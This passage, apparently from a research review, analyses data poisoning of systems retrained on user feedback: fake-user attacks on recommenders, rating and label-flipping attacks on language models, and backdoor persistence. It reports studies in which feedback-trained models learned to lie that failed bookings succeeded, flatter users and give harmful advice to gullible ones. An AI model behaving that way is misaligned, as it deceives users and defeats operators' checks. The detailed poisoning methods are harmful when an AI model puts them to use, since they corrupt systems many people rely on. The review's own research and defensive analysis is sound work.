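| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Amazon Industrial | 0.5% of histories | +36.7 points after the trigger (top 10) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MicroLens videos | 0.5% of histories | +23.2 points after the trigger (top 10) |

The gains in the last column are for three different groups of people, so a gain of 36.7 points among shoppers who have just looked at one product may reach fewer people than a gain of 4 points among all users.

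### How realistic the experiments are

All three studies added fake user histories to an old public dataset, trained the targeted recommender once and inspected its recommendations. No real users saw those recommendations, and an item in a top-ten list may get no clicks. None of the studies ran a second training cycle, in which the recommender would have trained on people's responses to the promoted item.

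The datasets are also small. The largest in the first two studies has 35,598 users, so it is hard to say what an attack on a large platform would require. If the share of fake users is what matters, a 0.05% share on a platform with a million users would be 500 accounts, but nobody in these studies tested whether the effect holds at that size. Mao and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about industrial platforms.

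The attackers also had information that a real attacker might not have. DDSP and IndirectAD both trained their stand-in models on part of the same dataset as the victim, and IndirectAD would probably do worse with data from an unrelated site. AlignPoison's attacker can submit any history to the recommender and read the resulting list. If a shop offered no such interface, the attacker would have to act out each history with an account. The attack may not need many queries, though. On MicroLens, 100 queries were enough for a gain of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 when the attacker examined every candidate.

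None of the experiments tested the fake users against a platform's account checks, such as registration limits or tests for automated behaviour. These checks raise the attacker's costs but have not stopped people from obtaining accounts in bulk. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an early account of Google's email defences, reports that spammers used programs to create thousands of accounts and sent the puzzles meant to stop them to human solvers. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses. A determined attacker could therefore obtain a few hundred accounts. It may cost more to make those accounts behave like customers, and perhaps buy things, for long enough to enter the training data.

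### Campaigns against live systems

The clearest first-hand account of people attacking a learning system through its feedback comes from Gmail. Taylor and colleagues explain that Gmail uses clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to update each sender's reputation score and to learn new filtering rules. Many users seldom or never report anything, so anyone who reports in bulk has more influence.

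According to Bursztein, who worked on these defences at Google, some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts to skew its spam classifier this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. NIST's taxonomy probably refers to the same campaigns, but it describes attackers sending millions of emails, whereas Bursztein says they used false reports. He does not say that any of the attempts changed what the filter let through.

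In other well-documented cases, false feedback changed the counts or ratings used to rank items. TechNode's *Alibaba sues click farm company to burnish reputation* (2016) reports that merchants on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, hired click farms to produce fake sales, ratings and reviews because search results depended on all three. Caixin Global's *The Fake Engagement Powering China's Internet* (2019) also reports that Taobao often ranked products by the number sold. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores, an incident Bursztein also describes. A false sale or rating can change such a ranking even if no model is retrained, and the operator can reverse the change by deleting the record and recalculating the ranking.

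A fraud on Taobao called "Ride Item's Coattails" resembles the experiments more closely. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, describe attackers who click on popular products and a low-quality one, so that the recommender links them and shows the low-quality product to more people. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom work at Alibaba, say in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* that the fraud is common there and that organised groups carry it out. The method is essentially IndirectAD's without the calculations. Both papers are about detecting the false clicks, not about how much exposure the clicks gained. If the recommender simply counts how often the same people click on two products, this fraud also raises a count, though a less visible one.

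Researchers have also attacked live sites. Mao and colleagues cite one team that injected fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon by making visitors' browsers send requests without the visitors' knowledge, which avoids the need for fake accounts. They also cite *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*, a 2017 study by Yang, Gong and Cai. Its attack, whose targets included YouTube, eBay and Yelp, made it look as if the same people were visiting two items.

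Little public evidence shows whether a hostile campaign has ever changed a retrained recommender. An operator that had identified the fake accounts could test this by training one policy with those accounts' records and one without, then comparing their recommendations. No such comparison appears to be public for any of these campaigns.

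## User ratings that retrain language models

A chatbot writes a new reply to every prompt, so a user can partly control what the reply says by wording the prompt carefully, and can then rate it. In the terms of the news recommender, this user influences the action as well as supplying the reward. A fake shopper, by contrast, can promote only items that the shop already sells.

### From ratings to training data

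Each rated reply makes one record, in which the context is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Cursor infers its reward from what users do with the editor's suggestions, whereas a chatbot's operator can also use explicit ratings.

One way to use ratings is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate a reply. The operator then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team built a dataset of 1 million replies, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot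 on this score together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on the heart score received hearts 28% more often than a version trained without it.

Ratings are scarce, so anyone who rates in bulk has extra influence, as with spam reports in Gmail. A person who put a heart on every reply would leave as many hearts as 1,000 people who chatted equally often and gave hearts at Meta's average rate. The dataset had about 100,000 examples with a heart, so even this person would have little effect on the reward model as a whole, but they could dominate the ratings on an obscure subject.

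Han and colleagues acknowledge that some feedback is adversarial, but they left it in. They had tried filtering out records that taught the reward model to mark down justified refusals, but this helped little, and they relied on the safety score to compensate. A false statement that looks harmless might still get a good safety score.

Operators can also skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot's probabilities directly, an approach known as preference tuning. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and let π₀(y | x) be the same probability before training. The change is

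r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

which is zero at the start and rises as the reply becomes more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, where someone has marked one as better. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β[r(x, better) − r(x, worse)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β determines how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

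Thumbs ratings usually come singly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that this suits a different method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which minimises

1 − σ(fβ[r(x, y) − z₀(x)]).

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z₀ is the average of *r* over the replies the model would currently give to the prompt. A thumbs-up therefore makes a reply more likely, and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. Neither formula has a term for whether the reply is true.

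### Planting an answer with ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has only an ordinary account. The attacker can write prompts and rate replies but cannot write the replies, so they can reinforce a false answer only if the model first produces it. They therefore write prompts to which the model gives the false answer about half of the time and an ordinary answer otherwise, then rate the false answer up and the ordinary one down. If the operator trains on these ratings, the false answer becomes more likely for every user.

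A rough calculation shows why the attack works best when the model gives the false answer half the time. If the model gives that answer with probability *p*, the attacker can reward it in a share *p* of attempts. Each thumbs-up raises the answer's odds by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, since an answer that is already certain cannot become more likely. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%.

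It was easy to get models to give the attacker's answer. GPT-5 gave it in 43% of trials, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, the small 7-billion-parameter model used in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its replies. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on any ratings.

They trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The false answers described an invented animal as if it existed. Afterwards, the team asked multiple-choice questions that offered one true and one false statement about the animal, without the attacker's special wording:

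| Training | Questions answered the attacker's way |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Ratings of replies to the attacker's prompts | 51% |
| The same, with an ordinary question about the animal added to each prompt | 65% |
| False answers written directly into the training data | 97% |

Adding the ordinary question probably helped because it made the training prompts more like the test prompts. The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with direct access to the data, and around 60% after the attacks that used only ratings.

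Random guessing between two options would pick the false one half of the time. The 51% result therefore means that the attack removed the model's strong tendency to choose the true option, but not that it taught the model to favor the false one. The 65% result is clearer evidence of a planted answer.

The team also planted false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. The untrained model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to 80.7%. When the team varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in this part of the study, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records and only slightly on their share. With 100 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

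The clean records in the experiment were general feedback, so few of them would have contradicted the false headlines. On a real service, many people would ask about the stock market and some would rate false answers down, which the experiment did not simulate. The attack is probably most dangerous on subjects that few other users ask about.

In a third test, the attacker promoted code that connects to a financial website without checking the site's identity, which would let someone intercept the data. The trained model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and included the flaw in 60% of its answers when asked to write the code.

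### Open questions and a second training method

Users normally ask a chatbot open questions instead of offering it two statements. According to the abstract of the *LLM Hypnosis* version listed for ICLR 2026, the effects persist under both KTO and DPO. The later version's detailed results are more mixed, because it adds tests with open questions and with DPO.

Insecure code was the only case where ratings reliably changed open answers at the usual amounts of data. With 1,000 to 5,000 records, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. When Hillel and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 records, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. They suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict what it knows.

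The attack that wrote false answers directly into the data succeeded on 93% of open questions, so preference tuning can teach a model false facts. The ratings attack seems to be weak because its effects carry over poorly from the attacker's contrived prompts to ordinary questions. An attacker who found more natural prompts might do better.

For the attack under DPO, the paper reports a false-choice rate of 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers. It is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or an increase over the untrained model. Either way, it is far below the 65% under KTO, although the paper calls the two results comparable. The DPO result is weak evidence that the vulnerability extends to other training methods.

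The experiments favour the attacker in other ways. Few operators would receive a tenth of their feedback from one person, although 200 ratings is not many if the number matters rather than the share. The team also generated the poisoned records with a program, using prepared prompts and answers, and tested separately whether models would comply with such prompts. Zephyr is much smaller than the models that companies now deploy, and the largest training set had about 10,000 records, compared with Meta's million. The study gives good evidence that ratings can change what a model treats as true, but it does little to show how many ratings an attack on a commercial chatbot would take.

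### Choosing which preferences to flip

An attacker with access to the stored comparisons could instead reverse some of the labels, so that the worse reply appears as the better one. Paid annotators and malware on users' devices could do the same to the labels they supply. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that in one language-model task, flipping 0.3% of the labels made a reward model favour the attacker's chosen replies nearly 100% of the time. Flipping the comparisons most similar to the target often worked as well as selecting them through more elaborate calculations, much as the attacker on the news site altered the records of readers who resembled the target reader. Wu and colleagues also note that a preference has no correct answer to check against, so a flipped label may look like an unusual opinion.

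Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out which labels an attacker should flip when the victim uses DPO. Their analysis covers log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of numbers ψ describes each pair of prompt and reply, and training adjusts only a list of weights θ. The probability of a reply is proportional to e^(ψᵀθ).

Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. If the model assigns probability *c* to the preference recorded in one comparison, that comparison pushes the weights towards the better reply with a strength of β(1 − *c*). If an attacker flips the label, the comparison pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of β*c*. The total change is β(1 − *c*) + β*c* = β, whatever the value of *c*. With β = 0.1, for example, the push reverses from 0.02 one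 way to 0.08 the other if the model is 80% confident in the original label, and from 0.05 one way to 0.05 the other if it is 50% confident, a change of 0.1 in both cases.

Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed vector,

vᵢ = β[ψ(better reply) − ψ(worse reply)],

that the attacker can calculate once, without knowing how training will proceed. Training settles where the gradient is zero. If g† is the gradient that the clean data would produce at the attacker's target weights, the attacker has to

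flip as few labels as possible so that the vectors vᵢ of the flipped comparisons add up to −g†.

This is like making an exact sum from a handful of banknotes, each of which can be used only once, except that each note also has a direction. Yang and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of comparisons. There may also be no solution, because an attacker who can only flip labels has a finite set of totals to choose from, whereas one who could enter any number as a reward could fine-tune the total.

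The same reasoning gives a minimum number of flips. The lists ψ have length at most 1, so no single flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. If g† has length 10 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 50. The real number may be much higher, because the shifts rarely all point the right way. A second result takes their directions into account. For example, 100 flips that each shift the gradient by 0.2 can produce a total shift of 20 if the shifts all point in the same direction, but at most 2 if they are all at right angles to one another. An operator could use this result to show that an attacker with a given budget cannot reach a given target. If the result doesn't rule out an attack, that does not prove that one exists.

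Yang and colleagues developed two methods for finding the flips. One uses techniques for finding short vectors in a grid of points and is practical only for small sets of comparisons. The other is greedy and repeatedly chooses the comparison whose vector best aligns with what remains of the total.

They tested both methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where a correct answer was to flip seven labels. Both methods found all seven flips, the greedy one in about 0.00014 seconds and the other in 0.69 seconds. They measured the distance between policies by summing the differences in their probabilities. After retraining on the flipped labels, the policy was about 0.012 from the target policy and 0.224 from the clean one.

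However, the team created each target by picking flips at random and calculating where they would lead, so an exact solution was certain to exist. Real attackers would have no such guarantee for a target they chose. The fixed shift is also specific to log-linear policies. In a neural network whose internal representations change during training, the effect of a flip depends on the current weights, so an attacker could use these calculations only as an approximation.

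### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

An outsider is more likely to add comparisons than to alter existing ones. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to plant a target policy. They analysed DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on the comparisons. They assumed the attacker could write both replies in a pair and find replies whose descriptions differ in any way required. A user with a rating button has much less control.

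For RLHF with a single reply per conversation, they proved that an attack exists with no more than about

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / 0.278

added comparisons. Here *n* is the number of existing comparisons, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and ω† is a set of reward weights that makes the target policy best. If ω† has length 1, this allows about seven new comparisons for every existing one. The attack simply overwhelms the original data, using many copies of the same comparison, which an operator could remove by deleting duplicates.

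Yang and colleagues describe this work as showing that the number of added comparisons needs to grow in proportion to the dataset. The theorems establish less than that. The formula above is an upper limit on what the best attack requires, and a cleverer attack might need far fewer. Nika and colleagues also proved a lower limit for DPO, but it shrinks as the dataset grows. If *D* is the distance between the target weights and the original model's weights, less a small tolerance, the limit is approximately

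λD²/0.278 − n.

With λ = 1 and *D* = 20, the attacker needs at least about 1,440 comparisons if there is no other data. The guaranteed minimum drops to about 440 if there are already 1,000 comparisons, and with 2,000 the formula gives no guaranteed minimum. The existing data might already favour the target policy, leaving the attacker little to do.

The gradient analysis for log-linear policies suggests how these results could be consistent with the finding that 10,000 clean records barely weakened 100 poisoned ones. When a clean comparison concerns an unrelated subject and its vector is at right angles to the change in weights that the attacker wants, its gradient is the same at the target as at the clean solution. It therefore adds nothing to g† and doesn't increase the number of flips needed. A comparison that contradicts the target does add to g†, so if the dataset doubles and the new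 half opposes the target as strongly as the old half, the minimum number of flips roughly doubles. More feedback therefore protects an operator only to the extent that it concerns the behaviour under attack.

### Honest ratings that misled a model

Ratings can push a model in a bad direction even when nobody is trying to deceive the operator. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and soon found that it had become sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

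The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI notes that users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, may also have contributed.

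The company's checks before release did not stop the update. The update generally did well on the standard tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The live trial was poorly suited to exposing the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had helped to cause it. Searching for fake accounts would not have helped either, because the ratings were genuine.

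Meta's experiment had a milder version of this problem. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and when Han and colleagues put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to repeat affectionate farewells.

Williams and colleagues studied how far this could go by running a loop much like a retraining cycle. Simulated users talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and rated its replies. The team kept the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model. In this study, unlike most of the attack studies, the policy was trained over several rounds on feedback about its own behaviour.

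The original model behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Within a few rounds of retraining, it learned to support simulated users' wishes to take drugs or commit theft, because those users rated such replies highly. In another setting, the model had to make a booking with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

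In a further test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to give it to them while continuing to give the other 98% sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart because its prompt contained notes from earlier conversations, which described some users as, for example, gullible. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that forms without an attacker. Standard tests did not detect the harmful behavior. The original model scored 0.14 and 0.31 on two measures of sycophancy and 0.12 on one of toxicity, while the trained model scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10.

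Two countermeasures had limited success:

- *Mixing in safety data.* The model still learned harmful behaviour when as much as 75% of its training data came from standard safety datasets. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, which could give an operator false confidence.
- *Filtering with another model.* GPT-4o-mini reviewed the conversations and removed those that it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead began to talk users out of making one, which the filter was less likely to notice.

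The users in these experiments were language models that the team instructed to give exploitable ratings, and the notes made the vulnerable ones easy to recognise. The results show how such ratings can change a model in training, but not how common they are among real people. An attacker could try to create the same conditions with a small group of accounts that share a recognisable trait and consistently reward one behaviour. Williams and colleagues mention malicious ratings as one reason that feedback may be unreliable, but did not simulate such an attack.

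## How far the damage spreads and how long it lasts

An attacker who alters a log to reach one kind of reader usually changes what other readers see too. Ma and colleagues measured this with the *side-effect fraction*, the share of all situations in which the attack changes the chosen action, whether or not the attacker intended the change. On the news site, it is the share of visits that would show a different article if the site trained on the poisoned log instead of the clean one. Anyone with both logs can estimate it by training a policy on each and measuring how often the two policies choose different articles for a sample of readers.

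An attack on one reader can affect others because the site applies the same list of weights for each article to every reader, and the attacker can raise an article's score for the target only by changing those weights. If the logged readers are spread evenly in all directions, the smallest successful attack shifts the weights in the direction of x₀, the list of numbers describing the target reader. The article's score for another reader, described by *x*, then changes in proportion to xᵀx₀. The change is nearly as large as the target's if the reader is very similar, zero if *x* is at right angles to x₀, and in the opposite direction if *x* points the opposite way. Whether the reader then sees a different article depends on how far ahead the leading article was.

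In Ma and colleagues' tests on artificial data with five articles, the median side-effect fraction fell from 0.435 to 0.090 and then 0.035 as they used more numbers to describe each reader. The numbers for each reader formed a vector pointing in a random direction, and random vectors overlap less when they contain more numbers. The typical overlap between two readers is about 1/√d for *d* numbers, or 0.71 with two numbers and 0.1 with 100. Adding articles made no consistent difference. With two numbers per reader, the medians were 0.249, 0.317 and 0.224 as the number of articles rose.

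Ma and colleagues conclude that side effects will be small, and the attack hard to notice, in real applications with many features. That holds only if real readers differ from one another as much as random ones do. On Yahoo's front page they did not, since every reader's description included the same constant 1, and two of the three attacks there changed about half of all choices:

| Target reader | Article promoted | Clicks falsified | Side-effect fraction | Visits changed (of 163,667) | Visits by target readers |
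|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common type | No. 8 | 82 | 0.539 | about 88,200 | 5,508 |
| Middling type | No. 3 | 9 | 0.075 | about 12,300 | 106 |
| Rarest type | No. 8 | 19 | 0.504 | about 82,500 | 1 |

The attack on the rarest type changed about 82,500 visits to control one. Since all the false clicks were on the promoted article, every changed choice must have involved it.

Ma and colleagues take these results to mean that the side effect varies with the target reader, but the promoted article may matter just as much. Both attacks with large side effects promoted article 8 and placed some of their false clicks on the same records, while the attack with a small side effect promoted article 3. Three attacks are too few to separate the two explanations.

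### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

How long an attack lasts depends largely on whether the poisoned policy still collects the data that would expose the error. Suppose a recommender always shows the article with the higher click rate, pools all its past data and makes 1,000 displays a day. Article A has 50 clicks in 1,000 displays and article B has 40, and both rates are accurate.

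If an attacker turns 24 of B's no-clicks into clicks, B's recorded rate rises to 6.4% and the site shows B all day. Honest readers click B 40 times that day, which brings its total to 104 in 2,000, or 5.2%, still the highest rate. After another day B has 144 in 3,000, or 4.8%, and the site goes back to showing A. The attack's effect lasts two days and loses the site about 20 clicks.

If the attacker instead deletes 24 of A's clicks, A's recorded rate falls to 2.6%. The site then shows only B, whose rate stays at about 4%, so it never collects new data that would correct A's rate. The site loses about 10 clicks a day for as long as both articles remain available.

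More generally, *f* false clicks keep a worse article ahead of a better one until the worse article's total displays pass *f*/*g*, where *g* is the true difference in their click rates. In this example, *f*/*g* is 24/0.01, or 2,400 displays. B began with 1,000, so it needed 1,400 more. A took two days to return because the site retrained only at night. With hourly retraining, it would have taken about a day and a half. A busy site would also correct the error quickly, but two articles with nearly equal click rates could stay in the wrong order for a long time.

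Large side effects speed up this kind of correction because a larger number of honest readers see the promoted article. If the true click rate of article 8 on Yahoo's front page was one percentage point below its rival's, then by the same formula 8,200 displays would outweigh 82 false clicks. At the rate of visits in the log, with about half going to article 8, that would take around 12 minutes. This estimate ignores differences between readers and the exploration bonus, but it suggests that the attack would not last long after the next update.

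A lock-out, by contrast, requires deleting more clicks than it takes to put B ahead. Deleting 11 of A's clicks would be enough to give B the lead, by 4.0% to 3.9%, but an unlucky day for B could then easily bring A back, and honest clicks would start to repair A's record. With 24 deletions, B's rate would have to fall by more than a third before A returned.

Deleting clicks requires access to the log. Fake readers can also lock A out by ignoring it, but they would need several hundred visits.

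### Exploration, old data and repeated tampering

Exploration makes a permanent lock-out temporary, though it can still last a long time. If the site picks an article at random 5% of the time, A gets 25 displays a day. To climb from a 2.6% click rate back to 4%, it needs 1,400 honest displays, which add 70 clicks to its existing 26 for a total of 96 clicks in 2,400 displays. That takes 56 days. If 20 articles share the random displays, A gets only 2.5 a day and needs 560 days, and few news articles would still be worth showing by then.

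UCB recovers much faster because of its exploration bonus. With σ = 0.25, the value that Ma and colleagues used for clicks, A's score after a single day of showing B is 9.3% (2.6% plus a bonus of 6.7%), and B's is 8.7% (4.0% plus 4.7%), so A leads again the next morning. However, a site with such large bonuses often shows worse articles even when nobody is attacking it.

Discarding old data removes poisoned records, but it does not necessarily undo the damage. If the site trains on the last seven days only, A's altered records disappear after a week, along with all its other records, because the site has not shown A since. A recovers if the site gives articles without data a trial, but if the site treats missing data as a click rate of zero, it still won't show A. A short window also makes each false record count for more. Raising B's rate by one percentage point takes 300 false clicks when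 the site trains on 30,000 displays of B, but only 10 when it trains on 1,000.

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) proposed measuring attacks by time instead of by the number of records. An attack's *earliness* is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its *duration* is the time between its first and last poisoned records. An attacker may be able to create any number of fake records but usually cannot backdate them.

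Their test used 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, and the task was to predict each headline's section. Every month they trained a new classifier on that month's headlines alone, and the latest 24 classifiers voted. An attack that began five months ago can have corrupted at most five of them. If the vote is 18 to 6, switching five votes can only narrow it to 13 to 11, so the attack cannot have changed the prediction, however many records the attacker added. For a sizable share of the test headlines, an attack could not have changed the prediction if it began within the last 8 to 11 months or lasted at most 6 to 9 months.

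A classifier trained on only the latest month of data was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for one trained on the latest 12 months. The effect varied widely by subject. With 12 months of data instead of one, accuracy rose from 52% to 62% for travel headlines and fell from 59% to 26% for world news. An operator who discards old data may therefore lose a lot of accuracy on subjects that change slowly.

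The guarantee doesn't directly apply to a system that trains on its own logged feedback. Wang and Feizi assume that an attack doesn't change the data from months outside it. This holds for HuffPost's headlines, which did not depend on the classifier's predictions, but not for a recommender's log, which depends on what the recommender displays. If an attack in January locks article A out, the logs for February and March contain only genuine records but no displays of A, so classifiers trained on them get no evidence in its favour.

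An attacker can also keep tampering. They must add about 10 false clicks a day to keep B in first place indefinitely, because B earns 40 and needs 50 to match A. Deleting A's clicks takes fewer changes. On the site with two articles and 5% random displays, A earns about 1.25 clicks a day, and one click a day would keep its rate at 4%, the same as B's. Once the original 24 deletions have worn off, erasing one click every four days is enough. The live attacks that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied can require little tampering for a similar reason.

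### Backdoors after further training

A site that recalculates click rates from its log can undo an attack by correcting the records. A neural network may keep the effects of a record after the operator has deleted it, because many operators make each new version by fine-tuning, which starts from the previous version's weights. Later data may not remove a backdoor from the network either. Honest readers corrected article B's click rate because they saw article B, but ordinary users rarely produce a backdoor's trigger, so their records don't directly contradict it.

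Training a network on other data can make it forget what it learned earlier. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, planted backdoors in image classifiers, usually by poisoning 10% of one batch of training data. They then updated the classifiers repeatedly on clean images that changed a little each time, for example by rotating handwritten digits a further 4 degrees. They defined a backdoor's survivability as the number of later updates for which it still worked more than a chosen share of the time, which they set at half.

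All the backdoors weakened over time. Those planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those added in an update, and conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones. The backdoors faded faster when the images changed more, and repeated poisoning made them last longer.

A larger share of poisoned data did not always make a backdoor last longer. For simple models whose training loss has a single lowest point, Li and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of clean training steps needed to remove the backdoor, and this limit rises with the poisoned share. In the neural networks, survivability first rose with the poisoned share and then fell, eventually to zero, and Li and colleagues did not determine why.

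Raising the size of the training steps from 0.005 to 0.5 eliminated the backdoors, but after 15 updates accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on photographs. A schedule that started with small steps, increased them and then reduced them again removed most backdoors in one update and kept accuracy at 99% on digits and 91% on photographs.

Tests on language models have given more mixed results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier batches. One version weakened faster than another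 at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's initial success is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared ordinary triggers with triggers designed to survive. Their backdoor made a model refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared in a task about classifying film reviews. They first fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the same task, then on mathematics and programming. The table shows how often the backdoor worked:

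| Model | Ordinary trigger: at the start | Ordinary trigger: after clean examples of the task | Durable trigger: at the start | Durable trigger: after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

During the second round, Cui and colleagues mixed in some of the old clean film reviews, a common way to keep a model from forgetting an earlier skill. When they left these reviews out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%. Replaying clean records from earlier logs could therefore help preserve a backdoor along with the skill it is attached to.

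These are small models, and the attacker had access to the model when choosing the trigger and controlled its training before release. Someone who poisons a log would have neither advantage, so the ordinary triggers are probably the better comparison. Even ordinary triggers may last longer when later data concerns other tasks. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which backdoors planted through altered task instructions stayed highly active after fine-tuning on other datasets. Clean training also barely weakened BAFFLE's backdoors in robot control policies.

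### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Some operators retrain on a pool of old and new logs, which mixes poisoned records with clean ones. The clean records may not weaken the poison's effect. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

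In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can even make poison more effective. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 records contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on these records alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

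The extra training time does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned records alone, for as many steps as on the mixture, produced no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned records and no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were in German.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, the method that the news recommender uses to estimate its weights. In the poisoned records, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list. The model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and the penalty on large weights favours the task, because it is the stronger feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so nothing shows. Clean records contain the task without the German tendency, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In this account, the share of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger is

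L = 1 / (1 + *b*/*P* + *b*/(*a* + *qC*)),

where *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *b* reflect how strongly the penalty resists blaming the task and the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *b* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean records of the same kind raises it to 0.76, while unrelated records leave it at 0.03.

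The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German answers to zero. The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean records, 500 poisoned ones had some effect and 400 had none. With only 500 poisoned records, adding too much clean data weakened the backdoor again, probably because many training batches then contained no poisoned records.

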